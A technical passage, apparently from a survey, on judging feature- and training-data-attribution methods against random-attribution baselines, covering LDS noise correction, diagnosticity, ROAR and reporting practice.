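An LDS of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with one retraining per subset would be close to the ceiling, while the same score on QNLI would be less than half of that dataset's ceiling. If the model isn't additive, the true ceiling is even lower.

Noise lowers a method's score without narrowing the null distribution, so it makes real methods harder to distinguish from random attributions. With 50 subsets, a random attribution's LDS on a single test example has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A method with a noise-free score of 0.2 would be 1.4 standard deviations above zero. With one retraining per subset on CIFAR-10, its expected score falls to 0.095, about 0.7 standard deviations above zero.

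### Correcting for noise

Training more models per subset reduces the noise, but with a fixed computing budget it leaves fewer subsets. The correction from Vary and colleagues needs only two models per subset. It estimates the noise from the differences between those models and subtracts it from the variance in the denominator. For example, suppose that $\sigma_F^2$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 3.43 and each subset has two retrainings. The measured variance is then 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. If the noise-free correlation is 0.5, the uncorrected score is 0.5/√2.715 = 0.30. Subtracting 1.715 from the variance brings the score back to 0.5.

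The error bounds also imply that halving the error takes eight times as many retrainings with simple averaging, even with the best choice of $R$, but only four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate with two retrainings per subset had much less bias than an uncorrected average of 20.

A researcher who wants scores comparable with those in older papers can restore the effect of the noise that the correction removed. Many studies use five retrainings per subset, so Vary and colleagues divided the corrected score by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$ to estimate the score such a study would have reported. Their estimate used two retrainings per subset and matched the accuracy of the five-retraining protocol with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings in total.

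Attributions from a real method also vary randomly, for example depending on which trained model they are computed from. Averaging attributions from several models raises the score, and Vary and colleagues could usually predict the score of a large ensemble from two members. Averaging random attributions doesn't raise the score, because the result is still a random attribution, with the same null score.

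Too few subsets also bias the Spearman version towards zero. With $M$ subsets, the average bias is $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$, where $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, the share of subset pairs that attributed sums and outputs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kendall's correlation is usually closer to zero than Spearman's. Vary and colleagues remove the bias with a classical formula that combines the two sample values:

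$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. With four subsets, the typical error was 3.2% of the score from all 300 subsets. So few subsets are enough because LDS is an average over 2,000 test examples. Averaging cancels much of the random error but not the bias, so removing the bias eliminates most of the remaining error.

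The evaluator has to apply the same corrections to the nulls. Dividing by a smaller number also increases the random scores, and in the example above it would widen their distribution by a factor of 1.65. For a single test example, the noise correction multiplies the method's score and the null scores by the same factor, so the p-value doesn't change unless the correction pushes a score past 1. The correction does make scores easier to compare between models.

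### Removing the noise by fixing the seed

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) eliminates retraining noise by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so that training on a given subset always produces the same model. Noise therefore no longer limits the score. The method also computes the exact influence of each training example on the final model. With random 1% subsets of the training data removed, its LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B.

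Fixing the randomness also changes what is being predicted. The usual LDS tests predictions of how a newly trained model would behave on average, while Ilyas and Engstrom test predictions of how one particular model would have turned out. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than random guessing on Gemma-2B. These low scores may be partly because methods designed to predict average behaviour can't predict how a single training run will differ from that average. The scores therefore don't show how the methods would compare on the usual LDS.

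Noise matters most when the evaluator removes a single training example, because the effect of removing it is tiny. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that attribution values for individual training examples are often dominated by randomness in training. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues measured LDS while removing different shares of the data, with up to 100 retrainings per subset. Every method's score dropped sharply when they removed only one example.

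This could also explain why Deng and colleagues found that all nine methods looked similar to random on a metric that removes one example at a time. If the noise variance were 500 times the variance due to the removed example, even a perfect attribution would score only about 0.1 on average with five retrainings. A tie with the null would then be only weak evidence against the methods. Estimating $\lambda$ from repeated trainings would show whether the metric could have detected a good method.

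## Using random attributions to test the metric itself

An explanation method that scores no better than random numbers may be faulty, but if every established method, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, ties with random numbers on the same metric, the problem is more likely to be the metric.

Chan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a measurement after noticing that metrics contradict each other. In one example, they compared four methods' explanations of why a classifier classified a film review sentence as positive. One of the methods, Word Omission, scores each word by how far the predicted probability falls when that word is deleted. Sufficiency ranked Word Omission first and LIME last. Another metric, the share of top-ranked words that must be removed to change the prediction, ranked LIME first and Word Omission last.

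### Diagnosticity

The diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v)$$

Here $u\succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Chan and colleagues estimated it as follows:

1. Pick a text at random, and pick one of six explanation methods: LIME, Word Omission, or one of two versions each of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.
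2. Explain the model's prediction with that method.
3. Make a rival explanation by giving each word a random score between 0 and 1.
4. Score both explanations with the metric.
5. Repeat for 8,000 pairs, and count how often the real explanation scores strictly better.

They did this for BERT and a convolutional network on each of three datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG News). These are the averages over the datasets, in percent:

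| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| CORR (correlation with single-word removals) | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Random guessing would give 50%. Each average covers 24,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the order of sufficiency and monotonicity could be due to chance. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, partly because they need at most five model runs per explanation. Monotonicity and CORR need one run per word, or 193 for the average IMDB review.

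Even comprehensiveness is unreliable for judging a single explanation. On BERT, the random scores did at least as well as the real method in 23% of pairs.

### Ties

The 8.1% in the last row is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, mostly because the procedure counts ties as failures. That metric is 1 if removing the top word changes the prediction and 0 otherwise. Removing one word rarely changes the prediction, so both explanations usually score 0 and tie.

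Counting each tie as half a win makes the figure comparable with a coin toss. If $w$ is the share of wins and $l$ the share of losses, the result is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(w-l)$$

With 8.1% wins, this is at most 54%, even if the real explanation never lost. The metric therefore provides very little information about any one explanation.

Diagnosticity measures how well a metric performs on single explanations, so a metric with low diagnosticity may still be able to compare methods by their averages over a large dataset. Suppose that removing a method's top word changes 8% of predictions and removing a random word changes 2%. Over 1,000 texts, that gap is about six standard errors.

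### Useful rankings from uninformative scores

Monotonicity's floor on the toy model is close to 1, so a single score is nearly uninformative. Comparing two scores on the same input is still informative, because the correct attribution beats most of the other orders, giving a diagnosticity of 78%.

Diagnosticity depends only on which score is better, so adding 100 to every score would raise the floor but leave the diagnosticity unchanged. A floor of zero doesn't guarantee high diagnosticity either. Random attributions average zero on CORR, but CORR had a lower diagnosticity than monotonicity on BERT. An evaluator needs the floor to interpret a score, and the diagnosticity to know whether the metric can distinguish between explanations.

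CORR's 66.9% is also inflated by Word Omission, whose scores are exactly the drops in probability that CORR correlates attributions with. By the paper's formulas, Word Omission always gets a perfect 1, so about a sixth of the pairs are automatic wins. The other five methods must have averaged only about 60% to produce the overall figure.

### Are real methods more faithful than noise?

The procedure assumes that a real method's explanation is more faithful than random numbers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that checking this assumption would require a trusted faithfulness metric, which is what they are trying to find. They instead assume that the real explanation is more faithful with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and prove that the estimated diagnosticity is then off by at most $\varepsilon$. They argue that $\varepsilon$ should be small because real methods, unlike random scores,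 draw on the model's behaviour, but they don't measure it.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the metric picks the more faithful explanation with probability $D$, whether that is the real one or the random one. If the real one is less faithful in a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs,

$$\text{observed diagnosticity}=D(1-\varepsilon)+(1-D)\varepsilon$$

Comprehensiveness's measured diagnosticity of 76.7% would then imply a true diagnosticity of 76.7% if $\varepsilon$ is 0, 83% if it is 0.1, and 100% if it is 0.233. The metrics keep the same ranking as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, but their estimated true diagnosticities change with $\varepsilon$. If a metric's errors favour one kind of explanation, the ranking could change too.

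There are reasons to doubt that $\varepsilon$ is always small. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model. The trouble comes largely from completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. Take two models with one input each:

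$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Both outputs are 0 at the reference input of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But raising the input slightly above 1 increases $f$ and decreases $g$. Someone deciding which way to change the input therefore can't rely on the score, but can use the plain gradient (1 for $f$, −1 for $g$).

This is a worst-case result, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average over eight standard datasets. It concerns small changes to the input, while comprehensiveness measures the effect of removal. In the example, the removal effect is 1 in both models, so the attributions are correct for removal but useless for predicting the effect of small changes. Whether a method is more faithful than noise therefore depends on what its scores are meant to measure.

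### The same metric at 75% and 41%

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, repeated the test with five methods based on attention, gradients or comparison with a reference input. Averaged over four datasets, normalised comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 39.4% and normalised sufficiency 34.9%. On SST with BERT, comprehensiveness scored 40.9%, compared with 75.4% in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

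Two differences may explain the gap. Chan and colleagues' pool included LIME and Word Omission, which delete words to compute their scores and so have an advantage on metrics that delete words. Zhao and Aletras set the fall in probability to zero whenever removing words made the model more confident, which can create ties. Neither paper isolates these causes, but diagnosticity depends on the whole setup, including the methods, the models and the treatment of ties, as well as the metric.

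Some of the losses look genuine. In an abstract about the blood pressure drug aliskiren, the top fifth of words chosen by DeepLift, one of the five methods, included many repeats of "aliskiren", "from" and "in". Removing a random fifth of the words had a slightly larger effect (0.853 against 0.813), perhaps because those words were more varied. The advantage of real methods also tended to shrink as explanations got longer, since a large random selection usually contains enough important words to score well.

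Zhao and Aletras propose "soft" versions, which delete part of each word's vector in proportion to its score. Diagnosticity rose to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and 46.2% for sufficiency. But soft deletion makes the metrics depend on the scale of the attributions again. A uniform attribution of 0.9 erases about 90% of every vector and one of 0.1 erases about 10%, so two equally uninformative nulls can score very differently. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly objects that these metrics may penalise methods for how much information they remove, and it adjusts for the expected loss.

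High diagnosticity doesn't prove that a metric measures faithfulness. For example, a metric could just count the adjectives among an explanation's top words. Zhao and Aletras observed that attribution methods favour adjectives in film reviews, so this metric would probably score above chance there without running the model. Testing it against a null that also favours adjectives would reveal the flaw.

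### Tests where the better explanation is known

Chan and colleagues suggest avoiding the circular premise by using models simple enough that their correct explanations can be read directly from them. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) did this with decision trees trained on images in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. Even with the best metric, the scores for perfect explanations were 30% away from the expected value, and they conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. Their test checks the scores themselves, so a metric could fail it and still rank perfect explanations above random ones, as monotonicity usually does for the toy model.

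To test a metric for explanations in words, researchers can edit a language model so that it relies on a different fact, then write one explanation that fits the edited model and one that doesn't. The metric should give the first a better score. Tests of this kind on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B covered fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions. They evaluated metrics for explanations written after the answer and for chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.

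No metric was significantly above 50% on every task with both models, and none was significantly above 50% on the multi-step questions. The most consistent metric paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. It was significantly above 50% in five of the eight combinations of task and model, but never higher than 61%. Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens worked well for fact-checking with Qwen (82%) but badly with Gemma (28%).

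Ties affected these results too. When the filler test recorded only whether the answer changed, rather than how much its probability changed, its score fell from 82% to 0.8%. The Counterfactual Test, which inserts words and checks whether the explanation mentions them, scored zero in all eight combinations.

Editing replaces one assumption with another, that the edit works. A successfully edited model should usually assign a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. For analogies, this happened in fewer than half of the pairs, so some of the "faithful" labels there may be wrong.

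### Metrics that test different claims

A metric could pass all these tests and still be the wrong one to use because, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, measuring something reliably doesn't show that it is the right thing to measure. They construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. But removing the last two together lowers it by 19, because either one can largely stand in for the other.

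They then score three attributions. Infidelity uses single-feature removals, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

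A different method scores best on each metric because the metrics test different properties, not because of measurement error. Infidelity tests whether the scores predict changes in the output, sufficiency tests whether the chosen features alone are enough to produce the output, and comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on those features.

Comparing the attributions with a null isn't enough to evaluate them. The third attribution's correlation with the single-feature effects is −0.36, below the average for random attributions, yet removing its top two features eliminates almost the entire output.

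Faithfulness metrics also often disagree about explanations in words. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48% of common-sense questions from ECQA, averaged over four models, close to the 50% expected from two fair coin flips. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) looked at chains of thought that one test had labelled unfaithful because they didn't mention a hint in the prompt. Other metrics rated many of them faithful, including more than half for some models.

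Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of metric should depend on what the explanation is for, and illustrate this with loan refusals. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a refusal notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. This is reasonable if the aim is to divide responsibility without counting the joint effect twice.

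An applicant checking for mistakes would find it more useful to know how correcting each factor alone changes the risk score. Correcting the credit history or the credit use alone would lower it by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. But if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one doesn't change the score, so neither appears to matter.

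## Reporting a score with its null, and reading one that lacks it

Adding a null can reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known example with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test of image explanations that several popular methods failed.

### Losing to random pixels

ROAR addresses a weakness of deletion metrics. A network has never seen photographs with most of their pixels blanked out, so its accuracy may collapse whichever pixels are missing. Hooker and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the uninformative features first, the worst possible order, and the original model's accuracy still fell quickly. When they retrained the model after each removal, as ROAR does, accuracy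 didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

The full test on photographs works as follows:

1. Explain the network's output for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
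4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

A good explanation should make accuracy fall a long way. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed random pixels and the pixels that a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, scored highest. These are the accuracies, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels:

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
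|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of 15 noisy copies of an image, did even worse when applied to gradients. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left Birdsnap accuracy at 65.0%, less than two points below the accuracy on intact images. The only two variants that clearly beat random pixels were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 explanations before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

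According to the paper's text, the three basic methods did worse than random pixels at every removal level. In its detailed results, however, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed.

On Birdsnap, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the network's accuracy by six points, while removing random pixels lowered it by 29. Without the random baseline, the six-point drop would look like a modest success. A reader could not have guessed the random score, because it depends heavily on whether the network is retrained. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed at random, accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.5% with it.

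An uninformative ranking would score about the same as random pixels in ROAR. The rankings that scored 22 points worse than random systematically left useful pixels in place, which needs to be explained separately. People often summarise ROAR as showing that popular explanations are no better than random, which doesn't quite describe this result.

### The dispute over signs

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the problem lies in the ROAR test. To do well on ROAR, an explanation must find everything in an image that could help predict the label, so that nothing useful remains after removal. But an attribution describes what one trained model relies on. If the model doesn't use a helpful feature because another one duplicates it, a correct attribution gives the unused feature a low score. That feature then stays in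 the image, where the retrained network can use it.

Negative scores make this worse. Suppose a yellow beak appears in 30 of 100 photographs of species A and 90 of 100 photographs of species B, so the model treats it as evidence for B. In photographs of B, the beak gets a high positive score, and ROAR removes it. In photographs of A, it gets a negative score and stays. Before the removal, 25% of the photographs showing a yellow beak were of species A. Afterwards, all of them are, so the retrained network can use the beak to identify species A, a clue that the test itself created.

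Even a feature that supports the correct class can get a negative score. Classifiers usually convert a raw score for each class into probabilities that add up to 1. If two classes start with equal raw scores and a feature adds 1 to the correct class's raw score and 2 to the other's, the probability of the correct class falls from 50% to 27%.

Hooker and colleagues' results support part of this argument. When they squared the scores of the three basic methods, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign, the methods went from worse than random to slightly better. But signs can't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better still. Some of their advantage may come from another flaw in the test, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR persistently favours blurry attributions. Comparing them with an equally smooth random map would show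 how much of their advantage comes from blurriness.

Cai and colleagues' main remedy is to keep the highest-scored pixels and remove the rest. The extended version of their paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), reports the accuracy of networks retrained on a tenth of each image's pixels. ROAR retrains on the lowest-scored tenth, so lower accuracy is better in the "lowest" columns, while higher accuracy is better in the "highest" columns.

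| Method | MNIST, lowest | MNIST, highest | CIFAR-10, lowest | CIFAR-10, highest | STL10, lowest | STL10, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Gradient | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

The "lowest" columns reproduce Hooker and colleagues' finding, although Integrated Gradients and random pixels are effectively tied on STL10. In the "highest" columns, Integrated Gradients comes first on every dataset. Cai and colleagues expected that ranking from theory, so they take it as a sign that the new test works. This is weak support, because a test can't be independent evidence for a theory if it is trusted for agreeing with that theory. Integrated Gradients also benefited from using the same reference values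 that the evaluators used to replace pixels.

Beating random pixels in the "highest" columns also doesn't show that a method ranks pixels well. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's highest-scored and lowest-scored pixels both gave an accuracy 20 points above random, so the ranking can't explain the gain. One possible cause is that the pattern of blanked pixels follows the image, so a retrained network can recognise shapes from the pattern alone, which it can't do with a random pattern.

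The extended version suggests reading the two tests together, which largely solves this problem. Random removal gives the same expected accuracy in either order, so its expected score on "highest" minus "lowest" is zero, as it is on the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues. Integrated Gradients has a positive difference on all three datasets (2.0, 4.3 and 11.3 points), while the gradient and SmoothGrad have negative differences on CIFAR-10 and STL10. The corrected results therefore support Integrated Gradients, which had failed ROAR, but not the other two methods.

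### Planting a feature

A retrained network may reach the same accuracy by using different features, and then ROAR would reject an attribution that was right about the original network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* and avoid retraining by building datasets in which they know what the model must be using.

In one experiment, researchers labeled photographs of two similar bird species by coin flip, so nothing about the birds could predict the label. They then altered part of every photograph with the first label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network can only predict these labels accurately by detecting the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct attribution for those networks should fall almost entirely within the altered region.

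The score is the share of total absolute attribution inside that region. A uniform attribution scores exactly the region's share of the image, and random attributions score the same on average. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, with 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Measured from the 40% null, that is (69 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 48% of the way to a perfect score rather than 69%.

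Comparing a score with its null makes a bigger difference for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model with attention, which assigns a weight to each word, predicted the labels with over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. It gave them 8.6% of its attention. Uniform attention would have given them 7.9%, their share of the words, so the model's score was less than 1% of the way from the null to a perfect score. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%, which is still under 3% of the way.

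Explanations that select words without scoring them need a different null. Selecting every word would include all the articles, so Zhou and colleagues also measured what share of the selected words were articles. Models that select some words and then predict from those alone did nearly perfectly on this task, except for one that tended to pick the first few words of the review. The low attention scores were therefore not due to an impossible test.

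### A theorem about random guessing

The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved about SHAP and Integrated Gradients makes the comparison with chance exact. It concerns a user who wants to choose between two descriptions of how a model behaves near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and who sees only the attribution. Let specificity be the user's lowest probability of accepting the first description over all models that fit it, and let sensitivity be the lowest probability of rejecting it over all models that fit the second. Then

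$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\leq 1$$

A coin flip that ignores the attribution gets 0.5 for each, so no rule for reading the attribution has a better guarantee. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, so the total of its scores is fixed.
- The method is linear, meaning that in an additive model a feature's score depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
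- Some of the reference values lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave as described inside the neighbourhood and follow a few straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model between that neighbourhood and the reference values. This alters the feature's score without altering what the user wants to know. A suitable change can give the feature any score, so the same score is compatible with both descriptions.

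The theorem covers only the worst case, and real training might produce only models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

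Sarpong and Commey present the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so methods must disagree. That goes further than the theorem, which applies to complete and linear methods and doesn't concern disagreement between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex models. It proves that individual feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. It also says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, which seems unfair, because they recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, if the model's output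 can't change too abruptly.

The theorem can't show whether SHAP does better than chance for a particular network and question. An evaluator has to measure that against a null for the same question.

### SHAP and LIME with a null beside them

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, report such nulls. They trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's. This left 16 models for California Housing (eight features) and 27 for Wine Quality (11 features). They then shifted one feature at a time and checked whether the change in the prediction matched the explanation.

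The main measure is the Spearman correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute changes in the prediction. It was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on California Housing, and 0.29 and 0.31 on Wine Quality. Random attributions scored about 0.00. The Wine Quality scores are low but too high to be noise, because with 11 features a random correlation has a standard deviation of 0.32 on one input and 0.03 when averaged over 100 inputs with separate draws.

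The paper's main table gives a null for only one other measure, but a reader can work out the missing nulls or at least discuss them. The first number in each pair is for SHAP and the second for LIME.

| Measure | California Housing | Wine Quality | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.31 | About 0.00, as reported |
| Top feature matters less than bottom feature | 6%, 6% | 26%, 20% | 50% if there are no ties |
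| Models agree on the top feature but move in opposite directions | 1%, 2% | 14%, 14% | Unknown, possibly just as low |
| Models disagree on the top feature without a matching difference in sensitivity | 76%, 72% | 66%, too few cases | 75% if two conditions are independent |
| Fragility index (lower is better) | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.28, 0.26 | 1.00, as reported |
| Top two scores out of proportion to their effects | 51%, 33% | 70%, 69% | Unknown, depends on the tolerance |

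The 50% in the second row follows from symmetry, since under a random attribution either feature is equally likely to have the larger effect. Both methods score very well in the third row, but random attributions might do equally well, because models that make similar predictions will usually move in the same direction whichever feature the evaluator shifts. In the fourth row, both models have to meet a condition that each would meet half the time by chance, which gives a 25% pass rate if the conditions are independent. They probably aren't, because the models are similar, so the true chance rate can only be found by experiment.

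The fragility index shows why a paper should say which null it used. The index is the share of supposedly irrelevant features that, when shifted, change either the prediction or the explanation by more than a tolerance. Random attributions score 1.00, the worst possible value, presumably because scores that are redrawn each time do badly on any stability test. A fairer null would use the same random scores for every input. The explanation would then never change, so only changes in the prediction would count toward the index.

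### What to report

No standard yet calls for any of this. The ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 covers the model, the reference input, the random seeds, and whether the scores are signed or absolute. It also calls for a check with randomised weights or labels, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, but not a null. One of its examples gives an insertion score of 0.74 for an explanation of an image classifier, without indicating what random pixels would score.

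An uninformative attribution could do well on much of this checklist. Suppose someone uses a network's weights to seed a random number generator and gives every input the resulting list of scores. The list changes when the weights are randomised, so it passes the randomisation check, and it is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on the input. A reader could detect the problem only from the faithfulness score, and only if they knew what a random attribution scores on that metric.

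A paper could close this gap by reporting six things with each faithfulness score:

1. The metric, the replacement values, and the rule for choosing how many features to remove.
2. The null, why it suits the method, and the number of draws, including whether each input got its own.
3. The null's mean and spread, calculated over the same inputs as the method's score.
4. The average paired difference between the method and the null, with a confidence interval.
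5. The ceiling, or a statement that it is unknown.
6. The number of undefined scores for the method and for the null, and what the evaluator did with them.

This takes only a few sentences. Here is an invented example for a loan model with eight features:

> We removed 100 random sets of three features from each of 500 applications, replacing their values with the training average. The mean faithfulness correlation was 0.42. Shuffling each application's attributions 999 times gave a mean of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.017 between runs. The mean paired difference was 0.42 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.45). The best additive approximation scored 0.80. No scores were undefined.

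A paper with room for only one addition should add a row for the null to its main results table, because most readers will compare methods there.

### Reading a paper without a null

The methods section often contains enough information to estimate the floor:

1. Find out how the evaluator chose the features to remove. For a correlation over random sets of equal size, the floor is zero. If the sizes vary, the floor is usually positive when features help on average. If the evaluator removed features in order of their scores, the floor generally depends on the model.
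2. Look for sorting and absolute values. Correlating sorted scores with the outputs of cumulative removal puts the floor near 1. Taking absolute values before calculating a correlation leaves the floor at zero, but averaging absolute *correlations* raises it.
3. Count the features and the inputs. These determine how far a random score strays from the floor, and sometimes the floor itself. For example, an average absolute correlation of 0.15 over 30 features is exactly what random attributions would get.
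4. Check whether random attributions have an equal chance of any score and its opposite. If so, the floor is zero. If not, and no formula applies, treat the floor as unknown.

A table without a null score can still show that one method beat another on the same model and inputs, but not that either method's attributions contained any information about the model. The insertion score of 0.74 has the same limitation, because it depends on how quickly that classifier recognises images as random pixels appear. A random score from another paper can serve as the null only if the model, inputs, replacement values and removal steps are the same.

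Cai and colleagues' results for ImageNet show how the procedure works on a real table that has no null:

| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Each number is the area between two accuracy curves, measured from 10% to 90% of the pixels removed. For the upper curve, the evaluators removed the lowest-scored pixels first. For the lower curve, they removed the pixels with the largest *absolute* scores first. At each step they retrained only the network's final layer, which takes far less computation than ROAR.

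The floor here is zero, although the usual argument for correlations doesn't apply because the evaluators removed pixels in order. If every pixel's score is an independent random number, the remaining pixels are a random selection under both orders, so the expected accuracies are equal. Repeated runs with random pixels differed by about 0.2 points or less on ResNet50, so chance would rarely move the area by more than a few tenths. On Swin-T, a transformer, Integrated Gradients' 3.31 is probably above the floor but only about a ninth of the best score. Cai and colleagues describe its curves there as nearly indistinguishable from random. One possible reason is that opposing effects cancel. For the function $(x_1-x_2)^2$, with an input of (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone changes the output.

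With the switch from signed to absolute scores, the floor of zero may not hold for smooth random maps. If such a map has positive and negative areas, the upper curve would keep solid patches, and the lower curve would keep thin bands where the map crosses zero. The patches and bands could easily give different accuracies, so the floor for smooth nulls is unknown.

The extended version includes random pixels in its detailed ResNet50 results, so we can check what the missing row would have added. Each published area is the sum of the nine gaps between the curves, multiplied by 0.1. Putting the random curve between the other two splits each area into two gains over random pixels, one from keeping the highest-scored pixels and one from removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores.

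| Method | Published area | Gain from keeping | Gain from removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −4.4 | 7.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | −4.2 | 13.8 |
| Gradient × input | 13.0 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 9.4 | 12.1 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.1 | 15.5 | 14.6 |

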